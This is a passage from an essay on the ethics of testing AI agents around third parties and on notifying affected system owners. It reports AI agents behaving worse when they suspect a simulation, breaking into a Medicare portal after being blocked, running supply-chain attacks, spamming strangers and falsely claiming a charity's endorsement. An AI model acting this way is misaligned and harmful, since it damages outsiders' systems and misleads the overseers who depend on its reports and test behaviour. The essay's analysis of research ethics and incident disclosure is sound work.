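Closed tests may be an even worse measure of behaviour than of ability. An agent that believes its environment is fake has little reason to hold back, and one that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic ran into this problem when it simulated the incidents. In one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In a replication of the package incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was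 simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic can't tell whether they would have attacked a real system.

The incidents at Anthropic and AISI suggest that a live connection often doesn't resolve the doubt about what an agent's behaviour means, which weakens the argument for using one. Testers can't make an agent believe that the world it is connected to is real. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, although it was on the real internet when it uploaded its package. Anthropic's research model decided that it had access to a replica of the entire internet. AISI's agents dealt with real people, and in August AISI still could not be certain when they had understood this.

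One strong point in AISI's favour is that, by its own account, it had never before seen deception and autonomy appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Nobody had thought to build a closed test for an agent that invents a reviewer and argues with a student, and a simulation can only include the kinds of people and services its designers thought of. But AISI discovered this by accident, in a test designed to measure something else, and once it knew about the behaviour, it no longer needed to involve strangers to study it.

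### What the substitutes lose

A tester who wants realism without third parties has several options, and each gives up something different.

The simplest alternative to an open internet connection is to give the agents local copies of what they need. AISI opened the connection so that its agents could download tools, and a local store of tools would have served the same purpose. However, testers have to guess which tools to include, and if an agent fails because one is missing, the test underestimates the model. Staff can check the failed requests, add the missing tool and rerun the test, but a 48-hour deadline may not leave time for this. Copied websites also have nobody to answer the agent. It can read a copy of a software project, but testers won't see what it does when a maintainer says no.

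Simulated services are more realistic. The tester builds a code-sharing site, a package registry and an email system, and fills them with invented users. Agents can then write to these services freely without writing to any third party's systems. AISI did something similar after the incident. In a summary published on 28 September, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The simulations let AISI compare models on the behaviour that had surprised it in July without any maintainer having to read a malicious change.

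Simulated services don't reproduce how real people respond. A maintainer played by a script or another model may accept code that Demir would have spotted, or reject code that a tired volunteer would let through. A simulation can therefore measure how often an agent tries to deceive somebody much better than how often it would succeed. The agent may also recognize that it is in a simulation. AISI reported in April that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite initial countermeasures.

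The most realistic substitute is an organisation that agrees in writing to let agents attack some of its real systems, on the terms that companies have long used with human security testers. Owners of real systems sometimes want to work with frontier models. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study on the British government's website, describes efforts to apply them to the government's own cyber defence. Defending a system is less risky than inviting an attack on it, but the owner is involved from the start in both cases.

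A willing partner differs from a typical target, however. It will have made backups and warned its security staff, and it is probably better defended than the obscure domain in Irregular's scenario, which lacked several common protections. A partner also cannot consent for its suppliers or for the public registry from which it downloads software. The network therefore has to confine the agents to the systems the partner has offered, so that none reaches a similarly named site, as one of Irregular's did, whose owners have not consented.

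Testers can combine these methods, using a well-stocked local store to measure an agent's ability, simulated people to measure its tendency to deceive, and a partner to measure its chance of getting past real defences. None of these methods can measure how an agent treats a real stranger who doesn't know a test is under way. Studying that is research on people, and permission to test a model does not cover it.

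## Experiments that contacted people without their consent

AISI's agents argued with a student and a project's maintainers, which AISI had not intended. Other researchers have contacted strangers on purpose, or let their agents do it. In 2020, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota sent flawed code to Linux maintainers. From late 2024, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum under invented identities. In December 2025, a small nonprofit's agents sent thank-you emails to programmers and teachers who had never heard of them.

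### What informed consent requires

In the United States, the Common Rule is the set of federal rules on research with people. Under it, researchers must tell each participant that this is a study and explain its purpose, the procedure, the risks, how long it will take, who will see the data and the right to withdraw. The Common Rule applies to federally funded research, and many universities apply similar rules to the rest of their research.

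An ethics board can waive consent only if the study meets several conditions together. The main ones are:

- the risk is minimal, which means roughly no greater than the risks of daily life;
- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
- the waiver does not harm the participants' rights or welfare;
- where appropriate, the researchers tell participants about the study afterwards.

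A researcher who shows that asking would ruin the study has therefore met only one condition.

Deception is more common than a full waiver of consent. A psychologist might tell volunteers that a test measures memory when she wants to see whether they cheat. The volunteers know they are in a study but not what it is for. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows this if the study has significant value, no honest method would work, and nobody is likely to suffer pain or severe distress. The psychologist must explain the deception as soon as she can (called debriefing) and let volunteers withdraw their data.

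### Thank-you emails from AI Village

In AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, agents built on different companies' models share a group chat and pursue a new goal most weeks. Each agent has a computer, an internet connection and an email account. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that standard tests don't show what agents do with an open-ended goal such as "raise money for charity".

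On 22 December 2025, Sage asked its ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could that week. According to the project's own page about the goal, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. This condition gave the agents a reason to write to strangers but not to ask their permission first. The agents largely ignored the condition and instead counted the emails they had sent.

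Nobody has published an exact total. AI Digest reports "hundreds" and mentions 118 completed acts by the end of Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day, though the second figure may cover only one agent. A language model wrote AI Digest's account, and the card for the organization's *AI Village dataset* warns that such summaries contain errors and that agents misreport what they do. At least one date in the account looks wrong, because it places a complaint from Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, 18 minutes before the agent emailed him, according to the agent's own log.

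The best-documented email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs how Claude Opus 4.5 wrote him six paragraphs of thanks on Christmas Day. Pike replied publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. Van Rossum's answer was "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* notes that decades ago Pike designed a program whose messages fooled many readers of an online discussion group. This history may make his anger look a little inconsistent, but it doesn't mean he agreed to take part in Sage's experiment.

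Sage had a clear warning a month earlier. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The charity Heifer International wrote back twice, politely declining a tool that the agents were promoting. The agents then told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool, and in some emails they said Heifer had adopted it.

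Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, replied to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage had not worked out how to handle such emails. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that Sage should probably have acted when the agents began writing to charities. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* also quotes him as saying that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

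Binksmith is probably right about the time. If 300 people each spent a minute on an email, they lost five hours in total, far less than the moderator of DseWiki lost. But Pike objected to an industry that he thinks does great damage and then has its machines thank him, not to the lost minute. An organiser cannot know in advance which recipients will feel this way, which is one reason to ask for their consent first.

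Sage's published accounts of the goal mention no ethics review, and a private nonprofit may not have needed one. But the staff knew that such review mattered. Tekofsky reports that when the agents recruited 39 people for their own experiment earlier in 2025, staff stepped in to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

### Which rule Sage changed

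On 26 December Sage told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents began preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead, and 37 minutes later Sage had to forbid those too. A rule against one channel still allows contact through others, so it is better to specify whom the agents may not contact.

Sage has since written a broader rule that requires agents to request approval before they contact real people or post on websites meant for humans (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). Staff see the recipient and the text, and approve the message only if it should provide "substantial value" to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote to them first.

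Having a person decide on each message is a large improvement, but that person works for Sage, and the recipient still learns of the experiment only when the message arrives. A staff member could first write under her own name to ask whether the recipient would like to hear from an agent. Agents are also allowed to contact AI systems outside the Village without approval, but those systems have operators who may have to read the messages or pay for the replies.

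The new rule is still only an instruction to the agents. Willison at first thought that Sage should have switched off their email accounts instead. He then realised that an agent with a full computer and open internet access can send messages in other ways, so Sage would still have had to tell the agents not to send any. Blocking messages reliably would require much tighter limits on where the agents can connect, and Sage would lose much of what it wants to observe.

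### AI-written comments on r/changemyview

People who post on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The Zurich team wanted to know whether a language model could earn deltas, which would show how persuasive AI can be with people discussing their own opinions.

Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reports that the study ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments. For some of them, a second model first guessed the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The comments also used invented identities, including a male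 victim of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a black opponent of Black Lives Matter.

The researchers read every comment before it appeared to check for harm, but they evidently did not count a false story of abuse as harmful. iAfrica reports that they instructed the models to disregard ethical concerns, falsely claiming that the users had given informed consent. Anthropic's agents had also received a false statement in their prompt, that they were offline, but Anthropic believed it, whereas the Zurich team knew that its claim was untrue.

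The faculty ethics commission that reviewed the project approved arguments based on people's values, according to *META* (2025), a post by the forum's CMV Mod Team. The researchers then switched to personalised arguments without going back to the commission. They had applied under a procedure that doesn't require the details of each study to be settled first, so the commission had approved a less specific plan than the one they carried out. The university later told reporters that the commission had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, though this advice was not binding.

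The moderators learned of the study in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them as a planned "disclosure step". The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to apologise, review its approval and advise against publication. They told the forum's users on 26 April. Reddit called the study "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit began making "formal legal demands" of the researchers.

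The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but said the question was so important to society that they had to do the study anyway. The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It said it had no power to stop publication and that suppressing the work would be disproportionate, since the insights were important and the risks minimal.

The claim of minimal risk is weak because nobody seems to have asked the users how the exchanges affected them. The deltas that posters awarded could not show the researchers how a rape survivor felt after confiding in an AI posing as another survivor. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sarah Gilbert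 of Cornell University pointed to the harm to the forum, whose members now have to wonder whether they are arguing with a machine. A commission that considers only the risk to each poster will miss this harm.

In their draft, the researchers claimed that the AI's comments persuaded people three to six times as often as human comments did. They decided not to publish the draft formally.

### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

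The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs Android phones and most of the world's web servers. Thousands of people propose changes to it, called patches, by email. Maintainers, some of them volunteers, read the patches and decide which to accept. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether a contributor could get maintainers to accept a patch that seemed to fix something small but added a security flaw.

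In August 2020, Wu and Lu sent patches to the maintainers under false names. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021), describes three patches, each under five lines long. To prevent damage, they planned to point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch by email, ask the maintainer not to use the patch, and supply a correct one. They say that no flawed patch got beyond the emails and that their corrections fixed three real, minor faults.

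Lu and Wu did not consult an ethics board first, because they did not think they were studying people. When Lu publicised the work in November 2020, other researchers objected, and he and Wu then went to the university's board, which ruled that the study was not research on people. The maintainers had read the patches months before, so a different ruling could not have protected them.

The dispute became much worse in April 2021, when a doctoral student in the same group sent the maintainers poor patches he had produced with the help of a new analysis tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior developers, took them for another experiment. He banned contributions from the university and proposed removing 190 of its earlier patches. The student does not seem to have meant any harm, but the maintainers had no way to tell, since people from his group had deceived them before.

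Wu, Lu and the student apologised, and Wu and Lu withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. The three short patches had taken maintainers little time to read, but they then led kernel developers to recheck 435 of the university's contributions, which included years of honest work. In May 2021 the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that the vast majority were sound and that 39 needed fixing.

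The advisory board also reported that kernel developers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches from the experiment. The paper gives the impression that maintainers had been ready to accept these patches, which is hard to reconcile with the board's report.

### Why a board may find no human subjects

Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with them or from private records that identify them. A review board can therefore find that an experiment has no human subjects, even if it takes up many people's time, when the information collected is not about those people.

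Suppose a researcher asks her agents to be kind and counts the emails they send, but never opens the replies. A board could reasonably say that she is studying software, because she obtains no information about the recipients, even though they have to deal with the emails. Similarly, the moderator who cleaned up DseWiki would probably not have counted as a subject of OpenAI's tests.

Wu and Lu made a similar argument. They said they were studying the process for accepting patches, not the behaviour of individuals, and they collected no personal information. This argument is much less convincing for their study than for the email count, because their data were the maintainers' replies and their result depended on whether particular maintainers noticed a flaw.

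A board's judgment also depends on how the researcher describes the study. A researcher could describe this experiment as "studying weaknesses in a patching process" or as "sending faulty code to volunteers under false names to see whether they notice". A board that reads only the first description may never think of the volunteers. To apply the Menlo Report, researchers can simply list in the application each group of people who will have to read, check or delete something because of the study.

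Some experiments never go before an ethics board that can stop them. Swiss law on human research mainly covers studies of disease and the body, so a study of persuasion goes to a university committee that may only be able to advise. A company testing its own agents, or a nonprofit like Sage, may have no ethics board.

### Would asking first have spoiled the results?

Sage did not use this defence, and could not have. Its agents stated in their emails that the messages came from an AI system, so asking recipients for consent beforehand would have revealed nothing that could distort the results. Some people would have declined, and the agents could have thanked those who agreed.

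The defence for not asking consent is strongest for the Linux study. Wu and Lu said in their apology that they had not asked the maintainers because asking would have made them watch for bad patches. This is true if the only way to ask is to tell a maintainer about a specific patch shortly before it arrives.

But companies that test their own staff with fake phishing emails have the same problem. A manager approves the test, and the staff know that such tests happen, but not when. The kernel's leaders could have announced that some patches over the next year might be tests and let any maintainer opt out. Maintainers might then have been a little more careful than usual, so the researchers would have somewhat underestimated how many flaws get through, but they could have mentioned this in the paper.

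A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article similarly suggests that the researchers could have asked members of r/changemyview whether they would ever accept undisclosed AI comments for a study. The reader suspects that most would have said no. The suggestion is based on the work of the ethicist Sissela Bok. People can agree to a type of secret without knowing the details, as citizens do when they accept that an army keeps its war plans secret.

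The moderators write that they would have declined if anyone had asked. The Zurich team could have asked them without alerting any users, but it would then have had to find another forum or another method. A better design can sometimes solve the scientific problem of people noticing an experiment, but if they would have refused, they were unwilling to take part, which is what asking for consent is meant to find out.

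Before waiving consent for the Zurich study, a review board would have to believe that the research couldn't be done any other way and accept the claim that the risk was minimal. Defenders of the study can fairly argue that people who spread propaganda with AI don't ask for permission, and that the public needs to know how well such propaganda works on a real forum. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show that this was the only way to do it.

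The Linux study had less to gain from secrecy. Its three flawed patches were too few to measure how often maintainers miss such flaws. Even if maintainers had missed all three, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 5%. Wu and Lu had also already proved that flaws get past maintainers, without deceiving anyone, by examining more than a hundred earlier patches that had introduced bugs by accident.

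### Consent from moderators

In a statement that Administrata reproduces, the moderators of r/changemyview say they have helped more than a dozen research teams whose work later appeared in peer-reviewed journals. But they objected to the Zurich team's study because the team did not ask them first and went beyond observation.

Moderators can also take part in a real experiment. For *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (2019), Nathan Matias worked with the moderators of Reddit's r/science to display the forum's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Newcomers in those discussions followed the rules more often. Users did not consent individually, but the moderators wanted to know the answer and could have stopped the experiment at any time. Matias also co-wrote *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research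 Experiments in the Public Interest* (Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, 2025), which calls the Zurich study unethical but defends experiments done openly.

Moderators can't give informed consent on behalf of 3.8 million people, and the bus driver can't give it for his forty contributors. Moderators' agreement is probably enough for an experiment that moves a list of rules to the top of a page, but it would not have been enough for one that used an invented rape survivor.

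### Recruited participants

Researchers can instead recruit people who know that they are in a study. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, without telling them beforehand which. In some debates, GPT-4 received facts that its opponent had supplied about themselves for the study. When GPT-4 had these facts and the two sides were not equally persuasive, it was the more persuasive one about 64% of the time.

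This study addressed nearly the same question as the one on Reddit, including the effect of personal information. It was somewhat less realistic, since people debated topics the researchers had assigned and may have cared less about them than about opinions they had posted themselves. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting people who already use forums like Reddit and asking them to bring their own opinions.

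AI Village also shows that agents can deal with real people who have chosen to be involved. According to Tekofsky, 23 people came to an event that agents organised in a San Francisco park, and one agent's newsletter gained 98 subscribers in a week. Even during the week of kindness, agents answered viewers' requests and gave technical help. Sage could have limited that week's goal to people who had asked for something.

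### Debriefing

The Zurich team deserves credit for planning its disclosure from the start. But it wrote to the moderators, and the people it had argued with found out about a month later from the moderators' post. A proper debriefing would have told each poster which comments came from a machine and offered to remove their data. It would still have missed everyone who had read the comments without replying.

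Wu and Lu planned to debrief the Linux maintainers as soon as one of them approved a patch. That limited the danger to Linux's users, but by then the maintainers had already done the review work without a chance to decline it. Debriefing makes sense for people who agreed to be in a study without knowing its full purpose, but it can't replace their agreement.

### A copy of the community

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of r/changemyview. OpenAI had its models reply to old posts and asked hired evaluators to compare those replies with the ones people had written at the time, so nobody on the forum had to argue with a machine. However, the evaluators judged whether an argument would persuade someone, not whether it changed their own minds. The people who wrote the old posts also had not expected them to be used this way, so researchers who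 use a copy still need to take care with names and personal stories.

Wu and Lu could have built a private copy of the kernel's review system and paid experienced programmers to review a mix of good and flawed patches. They could then have used hundreds of patches instead of three. The programmers would have known it was a test and might have read more carefully, but Wu and Lu could have told them the study was about speed and debriefed them afterward.

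Sage could have given the AI Village agents a simulated mail server that accepted every message and delivered none, with almost no loss of accuracy. Nearly everything Tekofsky learned in November about false claims came from reading what the agents had written, and most of those emails had gone to addresses that did not exist. Sage would have missed the real replies, including Heifer's refusals and how the agents misrepresented them, but staff could have written some refusals themselves and watched what the agents did next.

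## Telling the owners of affected systems

Once an operator's agents have got into a stranger's system, it is too late to ask for permission, but the operator can still tell the owner what happened so that the owner can secure the system. In three incidents from mid-2026, OpenAI told one owner on the day it discovered its agents' involvement and another about four weeks later. The third said that five days after the story reached the press, he had heard nothing from OpenAI.

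### How long three owners waited

| | Hugging Face | DseWiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents acted | 11–13 July | 24 May–2 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | Probably by 22 June | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the owner | 20 July | Not by 9 September | 10 September |
| The public heard | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 4 September, from researchers and Reuters | 24 September, from the Australian government |
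| First action to notice | 9 days | More than 108 days | 83 days |
| Knowledge to notice | Less than a day | Probably more than 79 days | At least 29 days |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives that wait as 84 days, but it counts from the start date in US time to the end date in Australian time.

The least certain entry in the table is the date OpenAI learned about DseWiki. It is based on the researchers' inference that OpenAI's staff visited the wiki on 21 June and stopped the agents the next day. Reuters' sources said only that officials had known for weeks before the story broke on 4 September, so the delay could have been much shorter.

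Hugging Face waited the shortest time for notice. It also needed the notice least, because it had already locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face again before they were sure that the two companies were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' role the next day.

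### The break-in at the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November after a senator asked for them. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal where Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes statistics. The agent broke into the portal after it blocked access to some information.

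The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. The portal holds no individual patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". But in creating the file, the agent wrote to a third party's system, and it had kept going after the system refused it.

OpenAI did not notice the incident at the time. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs that began after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it sent five paragraphs to an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public.

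Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and its staff found the email on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The agency also told the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for the government's cyber security, on Tuesday. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in that email, but the agency did not ask for details until 22 September.

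Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September. He criticised the delay and the use of a public inbox. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and said Altman did not mention the break-in. Altman may not have known about it, which would mean OpenAI's security staff had not briefed the person most likely to meet ministers.

OpenAI seems to have chosen the inbox for its Medicare email by following its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. Staff validate each flaw, an engineer reviews the report, and OpenAI generally sends it through whatever channel the recipient has set up. This procedure suits a researcher who has noticed a flaw much better than an operator whose agent has already used one to break in. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", and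 Services Australia's staff spent their first working days checking that it was real. A telephone call that began with the break-in would probably have reached senior people sooner.

The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and whether anyone had broken the law. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked for the portal's data to move to a newer, better-protected site. The incident has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

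OpenAI's agents had also used three other Australian government sites, including the health institute's. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles considered this use "entirely normal", because the agents had obtained only public information. That description is too generous to the agent at the institute, which the later timeline shows had tried and failed to get private data. An owner would want to know about such an attempt, because the next one may succeed.

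### Why owners often notice nothing

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had not detected the breach. Services Australia's round-the-clock security centre apparently detected nothing for twelve weeks. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed its models' break-ins either.

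These owners were not necessarily careless. An agent that enters through a public page sends its requests among those of ordinary visitors, and one that uses somebody's leaked password looks like that person. If the agent only reads files, nothing stops working and nobody complains. The owner has at best a few odd lines in a log. An operator who has kept her records has the agent's whole transcript, including its task, so she is much better placed to discover the incident.

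Hugging Face detected its attackers, but that attack involved hundreds of agents. It also affected people who had far less chance of noticing. From 9 to 13 July, agents stored stolen credentials and other material in an account that belonged to a user of a service OpenAI does not name. They also took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. Modal confirmed that its own platform was unharmed, but that did not help the customer. When an agent misuses an account on a rented service, the agent's operator has to tell both the company that runs the service and the account's owner.

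### The dispute over DseWiki

Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents on the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI later denied that any of its lawyers had pressured the employees. Both statements could be true, since the employees complained about executives and the denial was about lawyers. Outsiders can't settle what happened without seeing the messages exchanged.

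OpenAI said it had not disclosed the activity because it did not consider it a security incident and had already reported similar behaviour, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases, and promised to publish its own framework.

OpenAI had some reason not to tell the public, because models often misbehave in small ways and a company that published every instance would make the important ones hard to find. But that does not explain why it did not write to the wiki. A private email would have taken little effort. If OpenAI did stop the agents on 22 June, it could have immediately sent the moderator a list of every page they had created. Instead he spent five more weeks finding and deleting them.

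On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. Two days later, Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, had still not heard from the company. Reuters had managed to reach him, which suggests that he was not hard to find.

OpenAI could also have disclosed the case earlier. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of anything similar. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

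### What OpenAI's framework requires

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI published it on 16 September with six reports on such cases. Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish.

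Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further work, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify third parties, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on this last track.

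The framework is an improvement on waiting for a newspaper to ask before disclosing an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI as conceding that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". But the framework's deadlines are for publication, not for notifying system owners, and the cases most likely to involve outside parties have no deadline. If OpenAI had put the Medicare case on the twelve-day track on 12 August, the target date would have been 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. On the slow track, the actual delay would not have missed any target.

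A better rule would separate the duty to tell owners from the duty to tell the public, because an owner whose server is still open to the same attack needs to know immediately, even though the public can usually wait for a careful report. The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI's own staff decide what it covers. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, shares that reservation but calls the framework "a step in the right direction" in NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

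### Notices to more than 100 organisations

On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activity and would notify others as it found them. It soon raised the figure to more than 100 organisations, a count that Tom's Guide says covers notices sent through 26 September. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the four Australian bodies are among them. OpenAI expects to notify more and has said its review will take months.

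MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI notifies organisations if its models may have bypassed their security controls or made an online service less available, or if misaligned behaviour otherwise harmed a website. This includes "agent spam", OpenAI's term for posts that may alter a site's information and have to be cleaned up, and OpenAI gives public wikis as an example. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated the messages on DseWiki as not needing disclosure. Under the new criteria, a wiki in the same position should get a notice even though nobody broke into it.

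OpenAI generally withholds the recipients' names and lets them decide whether to go public. This policy is reasonable because an owner may need time to repair a system before the public learns it was vulnerable. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how long each of the hundred waited. Australians know the Medicare timeline in such detail only because a senator asked for the documents.

The review is slow partly because there is so much material. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI is searching through roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. A smaller operator can avoid this delay by keeping a separate list of every outside address her agents contact. If she later learns that something went wrong, she can find the affected owners in minutes and read the transcripts afterwards.

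### Before the investigation is complete

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before it gave the Australian agencies a full account, and that it now accepts it should have shared its early findings sooner. There was some reason to wait. An early notice may identify the wrong agent or server, and the owner may spend a weekend on a false alarm. An owner who receives several false alarms may also stop reading the notices.

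In the Medicare case, though, the extra four weeks achieved little. Services Australia brought in its own testers to confirm the flaw, and would have had to do so even after a two-line message, since no agency should take a stranger's word about its own server. Meanwhile, the flaw stayed open for anyone else to find. Early notice also lets owners save their server logs, which many organisations delete after a few weeks or months.

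The operator often can't complete an investigation alone. On 20 July, OpenAI had the stolen credentials and Hugging Face had the record of the attack, and the two companies established the connection by comparing them. OpenAI's quickest notice was also its least complete, but waiting for certainty would have meant waiting for evidence that only Hugging Face had.

An operator should send a system's owner a short first notice within a day of having good reason to think her agents touched the system, and the notice should say which details are uncertain. She should then send updates at the times she promised, even if she has found nothing more. If she has many owners to notify, she can start with those whose systems are still open to attack.

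This would have removed only part of Services Australia's wait. A notice on 13 August would have arrived four weeks earlier, but still 55 days after the break-in, because OpenAI took so long to detect it. Only better monitoring during the run can shorten that delay.

In the first notice, the operator should also tell the owner when it plans to publish. The Australian documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A few days' warning lets an owner prepare answers for users. But the owner should not have a veto over publication, since owners, like operators, may want to keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

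### What to put in a notice

A useful notice contains:

- the time of each action, with the time zone, since an Australian administrator who knew only the American date would have searched the wrong day's logs;
- the addresses the agents connected from, because the name of a cloud provider fits thousands of its other customers too;
- the accounts they used or created, and the data they read, kept apart from data they merely could have read;
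- whatever they left behind, such as the test file on the Medicare server or a list of wiki pages;
- how confident the operator is, and which records she has checked;
- an offer of help with the clean-up, including payment if the work will take long;
- the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions.

OpenAI did several of these things well in its email to Services Australia. It described what the agent had read, mentioned the test file and offered a briefing. It also wrote that it had found "no evidence" of access to personal information. That wording is careful, but it reassures an owner only if they know where OpenAI looked.

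The operator should not delete what the agents left on the system unless the owner asks her to. That would mean accessing the system without permission a second time, and it could destroy evidence he needs. If she knows how the agents got in, she should tell him privately and leave it out of anything she publishes.

The retired bus driver has no security team, so a notice to him has to be in plain language. The researcher with the twenty agents might write:

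> On Tuesday 9 June, between 14:10 and 16:35 British time, AI agents that I run for a university experiment edited your wiki without your permission. I have stopped them. They created 41 pages, and I have attached a list of the pages and the account names and IP addresses the agents used. I don't think they saw anything private, but I have read only half of their records so far. Please keep your server logs if you can. I can delete the pages for you, or pay somebody you choose to do it. My name and telephone number are below, and I will write again by noon on Thursday.

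The system's owner may well take the researcher's email for a scam. She should send it from her university address, give him the department's switchboard number so he can check who she is, and ask his hosting company to pass on a copy in case he rarely reads his email.

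## Written rules from governments and laboratories

Security agencies from five countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026, a week before an OpenAI agent tried to reach the internet through the company's package server. It is written for organisations that use agents in their daily work. On 16 October, after the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, three US agencies published practices for people who train and test agents. OpenAI had announced its own plan by then.

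### Advice for organisations that use agents

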